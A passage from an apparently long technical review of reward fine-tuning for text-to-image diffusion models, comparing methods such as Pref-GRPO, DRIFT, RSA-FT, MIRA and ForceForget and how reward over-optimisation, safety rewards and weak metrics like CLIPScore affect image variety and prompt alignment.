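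D²-Align automates this correction. HPS compares numerical summaries of the image and the prompt, and D²-Align learns a single vector that shifts the prompt's summary. It first freezes the generator and searches for the vector that most increases the scores of the generator's images. It then freezes the vector and trains the generator on the corrected reward. The argument that this vector cancels the reward model's bias rests mainly on experiments.

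The table doesn't compare the methods at the same reward, because D²-Align stopped at an HPS of 0.343. But Chen and colleagues also trained Flow-GRPO on HPS and CLIPScore together, and that model happens to match D²-Align on both HPS (0.343) and GenEval (0.636). Its style coverage was only 0.133, compared with 0.253 for D²-Align. Adding CLIPScore, which rewards prompt alignment, therefore restored most of the lost GenEval score but not the variety of styles.

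### How tiny score gaps become strong signals

Wang and colleagues argue that GRPO amplifies a reward's bias toward glossy images when it divides the scores by the group's standard deviation. The bias could be harmless if it affected training only weakly.

HPSv2 often gives similar images generated from the same prompt almost the same score. GRPO ignores the scale of the rewards, so four images that score 0.281, 0.282, 0.283 and 0.284 get the same advantages (about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34) as four that score 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4.

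Now suppose the reward model slightly overrates saturated colours and adds 0.004 to the worst image's score. In the first group, this error raises the image's score from 0.281 to 0.285 and its advantage from −1.34 to 1.34, so training reinforces the worst image more than any other. In the second group, the same error raises the worst image's score from 0.1 to 0.104 and its advantage only from −1.34 to −1.33.

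Wang and colleagues show that the size of the update contains a factor of 1/σ, where σ is the group's standard deviation. The penalised objective makes the consequence clear. If σ is treated as a constant, dividing the reward by it gives

(mean reward)/σ − b · KL = (1/σ) · [mean reward − b · σ · KL]

The penalty's effective strength relative to the raw reward is therefore b·σ instead of b. With σ at 0.0011, this makes the penalty about 900 times weaker. Even if a developer keeps b fixed, optimisation pressure can differ greatly between prompts.

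The collapse into saturated images required both amplification and a consistent scoring bias toward saturation. Random scoring errors largely cancel over thousands of groups, but even a small bias accumulates because it pushes the images in the same direction every time.

Wang and colleagues note that HPSv2's scores varied less within groups than UnifiedReward's and that images from the model trained on HPSv2 collapsed sooner, as their explanation predicts. But this compares only two reward models, which also differ in design and in which images they score highly.

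### Comparing images in pairs

Their remedy, Pref-GRPO, replaces scores with comparisons. A second model, UnifiedReward-Think, looks at every pair of images in a group and picks the better one. The reward for image i is its win rate:

w_i = (number of other images that i beats) / (G − 1)

The program then computes advantages from the win rates with the usual GRPO formula. The resulting model scored 70.5 on GenEval and 69.5 on UniGenBench, up from 62.9 and 61.3 for the original model. PickScore, ImageReward and the aesthetic score all rose more than they did with the other rewards, and the sample images were neither oversaturated nor dark.

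Comparing pairs takes more computation than scoring each image. A group of eight images has 28 pairs, so one training step with four groups needs 112 comparisons instead of 32 scores. The time spent on rewards rose from 3 to 7 seconds per step, and from 5 to 22 seconds with sixteen images per group.

Wang and colleagues attribute the improvement partly to the larger spread of win rates, which run from 0 to 1. In a simple case, though, the larger spread doesn't change the advantages, because GRPO divides by it. If four images have a clear order, their win rates are 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, the same as before. The best of the four images gets an advantage of 1.34 even if it wins only because of a trivial difference.

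Win rates do limit outliers. If seven of eight images score 0.28 and the last scores 0.29, the last one's advantage is 2.65. In a strict ranking of eight images, the highest advantage is 1.53. The comparison model may also make fewer mistakes, since it compares two images side by side.

One experiment separates the benefit of ranking images from the benefit of a better comparison model. Wang and colleagues used the original UnifiedReward scores only to rank the images, then trained on the resulting win rates. In the sample images, this greatly reduced the drift towards darkness, so ranking seems to help even when the reward model is unchanged. But it raised the GenEval score only from 67.3 to 68.1, while switching to a model that compares images in pairs raised it to 70.5. On UniGenBench, ranking added 0.7 points and the new comparison model added another 5.1. Most of the gain in prompt alignment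 therefore seems to come from the comparison model, while ranking mainly helps preserve the look of the images.

### Why a penalty only slows the convergence

Even a reward that ranked images perfectly would score some above others, and training would move the generator towards the higher-scoring images. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026; not the Flow-GRPO team) argue in *Beyond the Dirac Delta* that this makes some convergence inherent in the training objective. With a penalised reward, the optimal generator gives each image a probability proportional to its original probability times exp(r/b), where r is the image's reward and b is the weight of the penalty. As b approaches zero, all the probability moves to the image with the highest reward, if there is only one. The Dirac delta in the title is this limit, a distribution concentrated on a single point.

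A larger b should prevent this, but in practice the program estimates the KL penalty from images that the current model generates. Suppose that the original model produces a pencil sketch in 5% of its images for some prompt. About a third of groups of eight images will then contain a sketch. If training reduces the share to 0.1%, only about one group in 125 will contain one. The penalty still reduces the share of images that have become too common, but the samples provide almost no signal to make sketches more frequent again. Liu and colleagues conclude that the penalty becomes less effective for kinds of images that have already become rare.

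The Vendi score measures variety and can be read as the effective number of different images in a set. GRPO training on PickScore lowered Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's score from 72.7 to 36.2 without a KL penalty and to 39.1 with one. Stable Diffusion 1.5's score fell from 79.0 to 36.9 without the penalty and to 43.7 with it. These figures don't show that every KL penalty would fail, since a stronger one would preserve more variety, but it would also hold back the reward.

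Their method, DRIFT, makes three changes to GRPO:

- For each prompt, the program draws twice as many images as it needs and trains on a closely clustered half of them, which removes outliers.
- It adds random noise to the encoded prompt, with more noise in the early denoising steps that determine the layout.
- It gives each image a bonus for differing from the others in its group, with an upper limit so that the model cannot profit from bizarre images.

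On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, DRIFT reached a higher Vendi score (44.0) than GRPO with a penalty. Its normalised PickScore was also higher, at 0.91 compared with 0.74, so the extra variety wasn't simply a result of weaker training. But the model still lost almost 40% of its original variety.

The first change is hard to reconcile with Pref-GRPO. Liu and colleagues blame large differences in reward within a group, while Wang and colleagues blame small ones. At the same reward, training on the half of the images with clustered rewards preserved between 9% and 31% more variety, depending on the measure, than training on a half chosen for its widely spread rewards. If small differences were the main problem, the clustered half should have preserved less variety.

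GRPO rescales every group to the same spread, so the advantages in both cases lose the absolute size of the reward gaps but keep their pattern, including whether one image scores far above the rest. DRIFT removes such outliers and ranking limits their influence, which may be why both methods help. Neither paper tests this explanation. Wang and colleagues measured damage to image quality and prompt alignment, while Liu and colleagues looked mainly at variety.

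### Exploiting the slope of a reward model

Gradient-based training uses no groups or standard deviations, so amplified gaps cannot explain its failures. Kim and Sim (2026) propose another mechanism in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*. Tiny changes to an image's pixels, often invisible to people, can completely change a classifier's answer. A reward model is a similar network and has the same weakness. Its gradient shows which pixel changes raise the score fastest, and these may be meaningless patterns instead of improvements.

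Kim and Sim measure this weakness as sharpness, the largest drop in reward within a small distance ρ of an image x:

sharpness = r(x) − min r(x + e), over all changes e smaller than ρ

They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPSv2 using one of Clark and colleagues' methods and tracked how sharp the reward was around the generated images during training. Greater sharpness was correlated with lower scores on two held-out rewards, PickScore (−0.80) and ImageReward (−0.67). This is only suggestive, because anything else that changed steadily during training could produce the same correlations.

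The proposed remedy, RSA-FT, tests the idea more directly by replacing an image's reward with a flattened reward, the lowest score among slightly altered versions of the image. Suppose one image scores 0.35 but drops to 0.25 after a tiny change, while another scores 0.32 and drops only to 0.31. The second image has the lower ordinary reward but the higher flattened reward. In practice, the program estimates the lowest score by moving the image one small step against the reward's gradient and scoring the result. It does the same with the generator's weights, so that the reward must also stay high after a small change in the model.

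Without RSA-FT, some models showed the usual sign of reward hacking. On a standard set of test prompts, AlignProp raised the HPS score from 23.57 to 24.93 but lowered PickScore from 20.55 to 20.21. With RSA-FT, HPS rose to 32.02, PickScore rose to 21.53, and ImageReward rose from 0.03 to 0.53. ReFL, another gradient method, lowered the newer Stable Diffusion 3's PickScore on the DrawBench prompts from 22.45 to 22.38, but raised it to 22.51 with RSA-FT.

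These results support flattening as a practical improvement, but they are weaker evidence for the proposed cause. RSA-FT greatly increased the reward that AlignProp was trained on, so it may have helped partly by making training work better. Some figures are inconsistent. AlignProp's PickScore is listed as 20.35 instead of 20.21 in one table, and the same ImageReward result for another method is listed as 1.45 in one table and 0.90 in another. The human evaluation had only 17 raters, and Kim and Sim describe it as supporting evidence. PickScore and ImageReward are themselves preference models, so they could miss a shared bias or a loss of variety.

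### Gradient methods compared with reinforcement learning

This mechanism suggests that gradient-based training is more prone to reward hacking than reinforcement learning. A gradient gives the pixel changes that raise the score fastest, whereas reinforcement learning can only reinforce images that the generator happens to draw, and those may never contain an invisible pattern that fools the reward model. Gradient methods also learn faster, so they start to do damage after fewer updates. In an extreme case, AlignProp's early version drew the same picture for every prompt after two epochs.

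Reinforcement learning caused the oversaturated and dark images in Pref-GRPO, and the near-identical faces and drop in GenEval scores that Chen and colleagues measured. It can cause these problems without finding invisible patterns that raise the reward. If HPS scores glossy images slightly higher, training can reinforce them because the generator already produces enough of them.

Gradient-based training doesn't always damage held-out scores. In Kim and Sim's experiments, plain ReFL raised the PickScore of Stable Diffusion 1.5 from 20.55 to 21.96. D²-Align also trains the generator with the gradient of its corrected reward, and it kept more variety than either GRPO method. But the reward differed as well as the training method, so this comparison cannot show that gradients are safer.

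A fair test would train the same generator on the same reward, once with reward gradients and once with reinforcement learning, and compare the images at the same score. Zhang and colleagues came closest by comparing AlignProp, a gradient method, with DDPO, which uses reinforcement learning, at a matched aesthetic score. Each had converged on its own style, but the comparison doesn't show which had lost more diversity. It is plausible that gradient methods are more prone to reward hacking through invisible pixel patterns, but there is little evidence that they are more prone to it in general.

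### Losing the prompt with frozen weights

All these methods change the generator's weights, so the model may simply lose its ability to follow prompts. Direct noise optimisation (DNO) rules this out because it adjusts only the noise, not the weights. *MIRA* (Zhai, Singh and colleagues, 2025) studies how DNO affects prompt alignment. Its formulas describe a single starting noise, but its experiments optimise the noise at every denoising step.

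When DNO was used to maximise the aesthetic score of Stable Diffusion 1.5's output for the prompt "an image of a fly", the final image scored highly but didn't show a fly. Over 45 animal prompts, DNO raised the average aesthetic score from 5.37 to 9.04. GPT-4o compared the results with the original model's images on prompt alignment, realism and the reward, and preferred the DNO image only 42% of the time.

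The DNO images had a CLIPScore of 22.96. Zhai and colleagues don't report a score for ordinary images from the original model, but they do for a method that generates fifty of them and keeps the one with the highest aesthetic score. That method scored 24.07, which suggests that DNO weakened prompt alignment. The loss is obvious with simpler rewards. When they rewarded darkness, DNO produced almost completely black images in which the white cat requested in the prompt disappeared. When they rewarded small files, a blue pig faded into a nearly blank picture, much as images did in the early experiments with file size.

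Optimising for the reward is enough to remove the requested content, even when the model's weights don't change. Forgetting and interference between prompts therefore cannot explain these losses. The original model would almost never generate these images from random noise, but the optimiser can search for the rare noise that produces them.

DNO already includes a safeguard against this, a penalty meant to keep the noise statistically normal, and Zhai and colleagues left it switched on in their comparisons. They show with a simplified model why controlling the noise may not be enough. Replace the denoising network with a rule that multiplies the current value by a constant k at each step and adds fresh noise with standard deviation σ. If two runs start from values z₁ and z₂ and k is greater than 1, then after many steps the KL divergence between their results approaches

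(k² − 1) · (z₁ − z₂)² / (2σ²)

With k = 2 and σ = 0.1, a starting difference of 0.1 gives a divergence of 1.5. A real denoising network is far more complicated, but the example shows that similar noise doesn't guarantee similar images.

MIRA therefore penalises changes in the distribution of images instead. Computing the exact KL divergence takes too much computation, so MIRA approximates it from the network's denoising predictions along the original and optimised paths. With this penalty, CLIPScore was 25.96. On a separate measure of distance from the original model's images, MIRA scored 0.063 and DNO 0.281. In a study, 100 volunteers preferred MIRA's images to DNO's in 80% of comparisons.

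Much of this protection comes from optimising less. MIRA raised the aesthetic score only from 5.37 to 5.65, while picking the best of fifty ordinary images raised it to 6.11. When Zhai and colleagues gave both methods the same computing time on 45 prompts, GPT-4o preferred MIRA's image in 53% of the comparisons for the aesthetic reward, close to an even split.

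## A safety reward that weakens prompt alignment

Preference rewards at least compare an image with its prompt. A safety classifier scores only the image, so it doesn't reward a generator for following the prompt. *ForceForget* (Han and Li, ICML 2026) trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 to stop producing nudity. Its main method combines a safety reward with an alignment reward, but the paper also reports training with each one separately.

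### What the classifier rewards

During training, the generator draws images for four one-word prompts: "nudity", "sexual", "naked" and "erotic". A classifier gives each image a "neutral" score and a "porn" score, and the safety reward is

r_safe = neutral − 2 · porn

An image that scores 1 for neutral and 0 for porn gets the maximum reward of 1. An image that scores 0.5 on both gets −0.5, and one that scores 0 for neutral and 1 for porn gets −2. Han and Li update the model with DDPO, 32 images at a time, with no KL penalty in the objective.

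The formula for the safety reward doesn't include the prompt. A portrait of a clothed woman can receive the maximum reward, but so can a bowl of fruit or an empty room, as long as the classifier is confident that the image is neutral. Han and Li warn that the safety reward alone could lead the model to draw arbitrary content.

The training is meant to make images depart from the four training prompts, since it should prevent a faithful picture of "naked". A loss of prompt alignment is collateral only if it affects other prompts. Han and Li therefore measured CLIPScore on captions from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with human-written descriptions. A loss on these captions has to come from spillover between prompts, which the covariance identity does not account for.

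### Training on one reward at a time

To measure safety, Han and Li generated one image for each of the 931 prompts in the sexual category of I2P, a benchmark of prompts that often produce inappropriate images. They then checked the images for exposed body parts with NudeNet, a detector they had not used as a reward. Their "nudity removal rate" is the percentage of images in which NudeNet finds no nudity. Stable Diffusion 1.5, a close relative of the model they trained, scores 78.3% on these prompts without safety training, so a rate of 90% means that nudity appears in about 10% of images instead of about 22%.

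| Epoch | Removal rate, safety reward only (%) | CLIPScore, safety reward only | Removal rate, alignment reward only (%) | CLIPScore, alignment reward only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90.76 | 31.05 | 91.94 | 31.15 |
| 20 | 90.12 | 30.64 | 92.48 | 31.05 |
| 30 | 95.70 | 30.26 | 93.56 | 31.02 |
| 40 | 96.24 | 21.16 | 93.45 | 30.94 |
| 50 | 96.13 | 29.84 | 93.89 | 31.01 |

Han and Li don't explain the outlying CLIPScore of 21.16 at epoch 40. It could be a misprint, a failed evaluation or a real collapse that reversed within ten epochs. The decline is clear without that value, because the other four fall from each checkpoint to the next.

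From epoch 10 to epoch 50, fine-tuning on the safety reward lowered CLIPScore by 1.2 points. The original model scored 31.33 on a larger sample of COCO captions, and ten other methods for removing nudity scored between 28.62 and 31.03. The loss is therefore moderate for this field, though CLIPScore measures details such as counts poorly and may understate the loss.

Over the last twenty epochs, the number of images with nudity fell only from 40 to 36 out of 931, while CLIPScore fell by another 0.4 points. One likely reason is that DDPO, like GRPO, amplifies small differences in reward. Once nearly every image is safe, the remaining differences in the classifier's confidence may have little to do with nudity.

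The removal rate also doesn't show whether an image contains a clothed person or an empty room. To check whether their full method still produced recognisable people, Han and Li used it to generate 2,750 portraits of 110 celebrities, and a face recogniser identified the right person in 90.7% of them. They don't report the same test for the single-reward runs, so it is unclear whether the safety reward alone removed people from the images.

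### An alignment reward that asks for clothes

Han and Li conclude that the safety reward removes nudity but weakens prompt alignment, and that the model is poor at removing nudity with the alignment reward alone. The second claim is hard to reconcile with their results. The alignment reward had the higher removal rate at epochs 10 and 20, but at epoch 50 it left nudity in 57 images, compared with 36 for the safety reward.

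The explanation lies in how they built the alignment reward. A captioning program, BLIP, describes each generated image, and a filter deletes words such as "nude" from the description. "A nude woman with blond hair" becomes "a woman with blond hair". CLIP then measures how well the image matches the cleaned caption and how well it matches a fixed sentence:

r_align = CLIP(image, cleaned caption) + CLIP(image, "a photo of person wearing cloth")

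Neither term uses the original prompt. The first favours images whose captions need no deletions, and the second directly rewards clothing. Han and Li report that the sentence about a clothed person helps remove nudity.

They also use the alignment reward without the safety classifier to remove other things, such as artistic styles and objects. In one test, an image classifier recognised 73.8% of the original model's churches and none of the fine-tuned model's. This can also have side effects. When they removed garbage trucks, the classifier's accuracy on the other objects in the test fell from 77.4% to 68.3%. They removed ten objects, one at a time, and accuracy on the remaining objects fell at least slightly in nine of those cases.

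The experiment compares two rewards that discourage nudity. The safety reward only penalises what the model shouldn't draw, while the alignment reward also specifies what to draw instead. With the alignment reward, CLIPScore fell by just 0.14 points between epochs 10 and 50, and the removal rate ended only about two percentage points lower.

Rewarding an image for matching an unsafe prompt would reward the unsafe content, so any alignment reward for such prompts needs a substitute for the prompt. *SafeDiffusion-R1* (2026) shifts unsafe prompts towards safe alternatives before computing the alignment reward. The paper claims better safety without losing the original model's capabilities.

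### How much of the loss was necessary

The combined reward in ForceForget rescales the safety and alignment rewards to the same range and adds them. After 60 epochs, 19 of the 931 images contained nudity, a removal rate of 97.96%, which is safer than either reward alone achieved. CLIPScore was 30.79, about 0.5 points below the original model's, while the safety reward alone ended about 1.5 points below. Much of the CLIPScore loss under the safety reward alone was apparently unnecessary for safety.

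The comparison is imperfect, however. Han and Li measured CLIPScore on 1,000 captions for the single-reward runs, 3,000 for the combined reward and 6,000 for the original model. The combined run was ten epochs longer. It also included a "safe adapter", a small added layer that changes how the generator uses the last four of the 77 positions in the encoded prompt. Han and Li don't state whether the single-reward runs had one. The adapter could affect CLIPScore considerably. When they applied it to 16 positions instead of four, the score fell to 27.92, a bigger drop than the safety reward caused.

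Han and Li report no repeated runs or error bars, and their results with other reward weights suggest that runs can vary widely.

| Weights on neutral and porn | Weights on safety and alignment | Removal rate (%) | CLIPScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, −2 | 1, 1 | 97.96 | 30.79 |
| 1, −2 | 1, 2 | 91.41 | 30.90 |
| 2, −1 | 1, 1 | 90.98 | 30.86 |
| 1, −1 | 1, 1 | 82.92 | 30.99 |
| 1, −2 | 2, 1 | 81.95 | 31.00 |

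Doubling the weight of the safety reward should have removed more nudity, but it gave the lowest removal rate of all. Unless the weights interact unexpectedly, variation between training runs probably explains part of this result. If so, the two-point gap in removal rate between the single-reward runs could easily be due to chance.

The table has one fairly orderly pattern: runs that removed more nudity generally had slightly lower CLIPScores. The safest run removed 16 percentage points more than the least safe and scored only 0.2 points lower. The safety reward alone lost 1.2 points while its removal rate rose by about five percentage points. This supports the idea that the combined reward improves safety with less loss of prompt alignment, though the effect of any particular weight is unclear.

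But the combined reward doesn't always protect prompt alignment. Han and Li applied their method to SDXL, a larger model that had a removal rate of 94.63% before fine-tuning. Fifty epochs of fine-tuning raised the rate to 99.03% but lowered CLIPScore from 31.41 to 29.85, as large a drop as the safety reward alone caused on Stable Diffusion 1.4.

Image quality suffered too. In the main evaluation on Stable Diffusion 1.4, the full method raised FID from the original model's 19.59 to 26.73 (lower is better) and reduced CLIPScore from 31.33 to 30.53. Han and Li show harmless images that became visibly worse. They note that reinforcement learning can push a model towards cartoons and illustrations, as Black and colleagues had found.

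Another experiment removes only the alignment reward from a system. Han and Lee (2026), in *Safe Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning*, left Stable Diffusion 1.5 unchanged and trained a small separate network to steer it. Every five denoising steps, this network decides how strongly to subtract an "unsafe direction" from the predicted noise. It is rewarded when an estimate of unsafe content falls, and penalized for strong interventions and for moving the image far from its original path. A final reward scores the finished image on beauty, prompt alignment and any remaining unsafe content.

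Removing the final reward raised the share of inappropriate images from 0.19 to 0.22, compared with 0.41 for the original model. It also lowered CLIP similarity to the prompt from 0.31 to 0.27 and worsened FID from 15.76 to 18.43. The final reward therefore preserved quality and alignment without making the images less safe. The test doesn't isolate the effect of rewarding prompt alignment, because the final reward also includes beauty and safety. The main results differ slightly from this test, listing the full system at 0.21 for inappropriate images and 0.30 for CLIP similarity. With those figures, the difference in safety shrinks to 0.01, but the difference in alignment is still 0.03.

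### The beach example with a bonus for matching the prompt

In the invented beach example, an alignment reward can recover most of the loss. Suppose the developer keeps the safety reward, adds a reward of 0.5 for any image that shows three people at the beach, and leaves the penalty strength b at 0.2.

| Kind of image | Safety reward | Combined reward | Probability, safety reward only | Probability, combined reward |
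|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: three people in swimwear | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| B: three people in coats | 0.9 | 1.4 | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| C: an empty beach | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.56 | 0.10 |
| D: a single swimmer | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.00 |

The share of images that match the prompt rises to 0.90, compared with 0.41 under the safety reward alone and 0.70 before training. The mean safety reward is 0.83, compared with 0.91 under the safety reward alone and 0.63 before training, so the developer keeps about 70% of the safety gain.

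Safety drops slightly because the bonus also rewards the swimwear pictures, whose share rises from 0.07 to 0.15. More optimisation pressure reduces this problem. At b = 0.1, the combined reward gives a mean safety reward of 0.89 and a match rate of 0.98, compared with a match rate of 0.27 under the safety reward alone.

At the start of training, the bonus changes the covariance between matching and the reward from −0.061 to +0.044. Matching images have an average safety reward 0.29 lower than the others, so a bonus smaller than 0.29 would have left the covariance negative. The match rate would still have started to fall, but more slowly.

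This assumes that the developer can perfectly measure whether an image matches the prompt. If the developer uses CLIPScore, the effective bonus could be too small.

### Rewriting the prompt and leaving the generator alone

A picture of a beach can be both safe and faithful to its prompt. With a prompt for unsafe content, a safe picture unavoidably loses some alignment. *Iterative Prompt Refinement for Safer Text-to-Image Generation* (Jeon, Oh et al., 2025) studied such prompts with a system that changes the prompt but not the image generator.

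Their rewriter is a vision-language model. It looks at the user's original prompt and the latest image, then either keeps the image or writes a new prompt for the generator. The process repeats for up to three rounds. Jeon and colleagues first trained the rewriter on examples and then used GRPO with the reward

R = (1 − harm score) + β · CLIP(image, original prompt)

where an image classifier called Q16 supplies the harm score. During reinforcement learning, the rewriter earns the improvement in R from one image to the next, plus a bonus of 0.3 when it chooses to keep an image. It should therefore stop when it expects another rewrite to improve R by less than 0.3.

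The experiments tested rewriters with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters on Stable Diffusion 1.4. They separately used BLIP to measure how well each image matched the original prompt.

| Rewriter | Maximum rounds | Share of inappropriate images | BLIP alignment score | Share of cases in which it kept an image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 1 | 0.18 | 0.2329 | 0.08 |
| 3 billion | 2 | 0.15 | 0.2190 | 0.12 |
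| 3 billion | 3 | 0.13 | 0.2122 | 0.15 |
| 7 billion | 1 | 0.19 | 0.2446 | 0.37 |
| 7 billion | 2 | 0.17 | 0.2396 | 0.78 |
| 7 billion | 3 | 0.16 | 0.2385 | 0.89 |

Without a rewriter, 49% of the images were inappropriate. More rounds made the images safer but less faithful to the original prompt, which Jeon and colleagues describe as a trade-off.

Part of this loss was avoidable. After three rounds, the larger rewriter was both safer and more faithful than the smaller one was after one. The smaller rewriter rarely stopped, even though the evaluation flagged only 18% of its images after one round. It probably kept rewriting prompts that already gave acceptable images, and each rewrite could move further from the user's request.

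The reward included prompt alignment throughout, so adding an alignment term doesn't guarantee that alignment will hold. One possible reason is that the terms vary over different ranges. A harm score can range from 0 to 1, whereas average CLIP similarity ranged only from 0.25 to 0.34 in Han and Lee's comparison of safety methods. Unless β is large, a gain in safety can easily outweigh a loss of alignment. Han and Li rescaled their two rewards so that neither would dominate.

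Jeon and colleagues used Q16 in both training and evaluating the rewriter, so the safety figures need some caution, though they also checked their results with another safety classifier. They averaged the results over ten sets of rewrites but trained each rewriter only once. The generator's weights never changed, as in Zhai and colleagues' experiments, so forgetting cannot explain the loss of alignment.

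### A safety classifier on Sana-Sprint

In *Aligning Few-Step Generative Models by Amortizing Sample-based Variational Inference*, Lee, Kang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Sana-Sprint, a newer generator that makes an image in only a few steps. As a negative reward, they used a safety classifier's estimate of how likely an image was to be explicit. Unlike Han and Li, they tied the model to its original behaviour by aiming for the optimum of the penalised objective.

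Their method, FAV, doesn't need to compute the probability of an image. For each training prompt, the program generates 16 images from the current model and 16 from the reference model. It then works out how each of the current model's images should change by combining three forces, which

- pull it towards the reference images,
- move it in the direction that increases the reward, and
- push it away from the other generated images to preserve variety.

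The generator then learns to produce the adjusted images directly. The reference images come from the same prompt, which discourages the generator from replacing every picture with the same harmless one.

Lee and colleagues trained the model for 100 steps and tested it on 32 new prompts that tend to elicit unsafe images, with 32 images per prompt and four random seeds. They used ImageReward and two diversity measures to check for over-optimisation. They report that FAV outperformed the other fine-tuning methods.

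In their experiments with an aesthetic reward on another few-step generator, FAV and the gradient method of Clark and colleagues both reached an aesthetic score of about 6.6. With FAV, diversity fell from 0.83 to 0.75 and HPSv2 from 26.14 to 26.01. With the gradient method, they fell to 0.55 and 25.00. FAV's advantage could be larger or smaller with a safety reward, which may affect different features of the image.

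ImageReward is the main check on prompt alignment in the Sana-Sprint runs, but a gain in visual quality could offset missing people or objects in its score. Keeping outputs close to the reference images may not prevent these omissions either, because FAV measures the distance between images using the safety classifier's internal features. If those features barely change with the number of people in a picture, FAV would do little to preserve the number specified in the prompt.

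## Safety tuning whose damage the usual metrics miss

Han and Li judged the side effects of their safety reward mainly by CLIPScore. In *The Illusion of High Utility in Safety Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Yousaf, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) re-tested eight published safety methods with a stricter measure of prompt alignment. They found losses that CLIPScore and FID had understated or missed.

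None of the eight methods uses a reward model. Four fine-tune the text encoder, and the other four change the denoising process. DES, the main example, fine-tunes the text encoder on unsafe prompts, each paired with a safe counterpart.

The findings about metrics still apply to reward fine-tuning, because FID and CLIPScore are computed from finished images, whatever the training method. The proposed cause is harder to apply, because it concerns changes in how the text encoder represents prompts, and DDPO, for example, leaves the text encoder frozen. The covariance identity doesn't apply to the safety-tuning methods, since they have no reward for a property to covary with.

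### Checking an image with questions

The stricter measure, TIFA (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023), uses questions about each image. For the prompt "A wet dog standing on a beach next to the ocean", it works as follows.

1. GPT-3, a language model, picks out the elements of the prompt: dog, wet, standing, beach, next to, ocean. It also assigns each one to a category, such as "attribute" for "wet" and "spatial relation" for "next to".
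2. GPT-3 writes two questions about each element. For "wet", these are "Is the dog wet?" and "Is the dog wet or dry?"
3. A second language model answers the questions from the prompt alone, and the program discards any question on which the two models disagree.
4. A vision-language model answers the remaining questions by looking at the image. The score is the share of its answers that match the expected ones.

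If all twelve questions pass the filter, an image of a dry dog standing on a beach next to the ocean fails the two questions about "wet" and scores 10/12, or 0.83. An empty beach should pass only the four questions about the beach and the ocean, for a score of 0.33. Questions also cover counts. For "A photo of three dogs", one question is how many dogs there are, with the choices 1, 2, 3 and 4.

The full benchmark has 4,081 prompts and 25,829 questions. To validate the method, Hu and colleagues asked people to rate how well 800 images matched their prompts. TIFA's rank correlation with these ratings was 0.60, compared with 0.33 for CLIPScore. Wrong answers from the vision-language model caused fewer than a quarter of the failed questions in their test, and faulty images caused the rest. Yousaf and colleagues used a newer model, from the Qwen family, to answer the questions.

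### Better FID and worse images of food

Yousaf and colleagues applied the safety methods to Stable Diffusion 1.4. They measured safety by the attack success rate, which is the share of prompts that produce an image in which NudeNet detects nudity. They averaged this rate over five sets of prompts, four of which were designed to get around safety measures. SAGE, in the last row, is their own method.

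| Model | FID (lower is better) | CLIPScore | TIFA | TIFA, food | TIFA, counting | Attack success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 17.23 | 26.5 | 76.3 | 84.1 | 63.6 | 67.6 |
| RECE | 17.51 | 26.0 | 74.8 | 80.2 | 61.1 | 18.1 |
| SLD | 21.85 | 25.5 | 73.9 | 82.3 | 63.0 | 59.8 |
| DES | 16.23 | 25.5 | 71.6 | 71.1 | 59.3 | 1.0 |
| Adv-Unlearn | 20.67 | 23.9 | 63.1 | 68.7 | 44.5 | 0.4 |
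| MACE | 24.87 | 23.8 | 62.6 | 54.9 | 55.5 | 7.4 |
| SAGE | 15.93 | 26.4 | 75.4 | 83.5 | 61.1 | 1.2 |

DES made the model safe, but it also lowered the model's TIFA score by 4.7 points, or 6.2% of its original value, and by 13.0 points on food. The usual measures showed almost no damage, as FID improved and CLIPScore fell by only one point.

FID was clearly misleading here, since it improved while prompt alignment got worse. CLIPScore did better than the paper's title suggests, ranking all eight methods in the same order as TIFA apart from a tie between DES and SLD. But its scale makes the losses look small. Methods lost between 2.4 and 5.1 points of TIFA for every point of CLIPScore they lost. CLIPScore also doesn't show which skills declined. DES and SLD both score 25.5, but SLD lost only 1.8 points on food.

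The conversion doesn't apply exactly to Han and Li's results, because the same original model scored about five points higher in their evaluation. It still suggests that the drop of about one point under their safety reward could hide a substantial loss.

Different prompts may explain some of the gap between the metrics. Yousaf and colleagues computed FID and CLIPScore with captions of ordinary photographs, while about half of TIFA's prompts come from collections written to test image generators. They therefore also computed CLIPScore for DES's images on the TIFA prompts, and got close to 0.30 in every category, including food. This compares categories within DES, though, and comparing DES's images with the original model's would have been more informative.

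DES also lowered scores on GenEval, which relies on an object detector. The average fell from 60.8 to 56.7 and the counting score from 36.9 to 31.3. The drop in TIFA is therefore unlikely to be merely an artifact of the question-answering model.

AlignGuard, originally called SafetyDPO, is the closest case to reward fine-tuning. It uses direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of better and worse outputs without a separate reward model. Yousaf and colleagues tested it separately on Stable Diffusion 2.1, where the TIFA score fell from 79.1 to 75.9. The activities score fell by 5.4 points, while the counting score rose by 1.1. Preference training can therefore cause a hidden loss of prompt alignment, though the evidence here comes from only one method.

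### How the text encoder changes

Yousaf and colleagues trace the damage to the prompt embeddings, the lists of numbers that the text encoder produces. DES moves the embedding of each unsafe prompt towards a safe target, and the embedding of "nudity" towards a neutral one. The same weights encode every prompt, so harmless prompts move too. To limit this, DES and similar methods add a penalty that, in its basic form, is

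penalty = 1 − (1/B) · Σ_i cos(new embedding of prompt i, original embedding of prompt i)

where B is the number of harmless prompts in the batch and cos is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings.

This penalty compares each prompt's embedding only with its original, so it ignores the relations between prompts. Suppose that the embeddings of "two golden retrievers" and "three golden retrievers" are 20 degrees apart, and that training moves each one 5 degrees towards the other. Each still has a cosine of 0.996 with its original, so the penalty is only 0.004. But the angle between them has halved, which leaves the frozen denoising network a much smaller difference to use in distinguishing two dogs from three.

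Yousaf and colleagues use two measures for this kind of distortion. One is the spread of the embeddings around their mean:

S = (1/B) · Σ_i ‖z_i − z̄‖²

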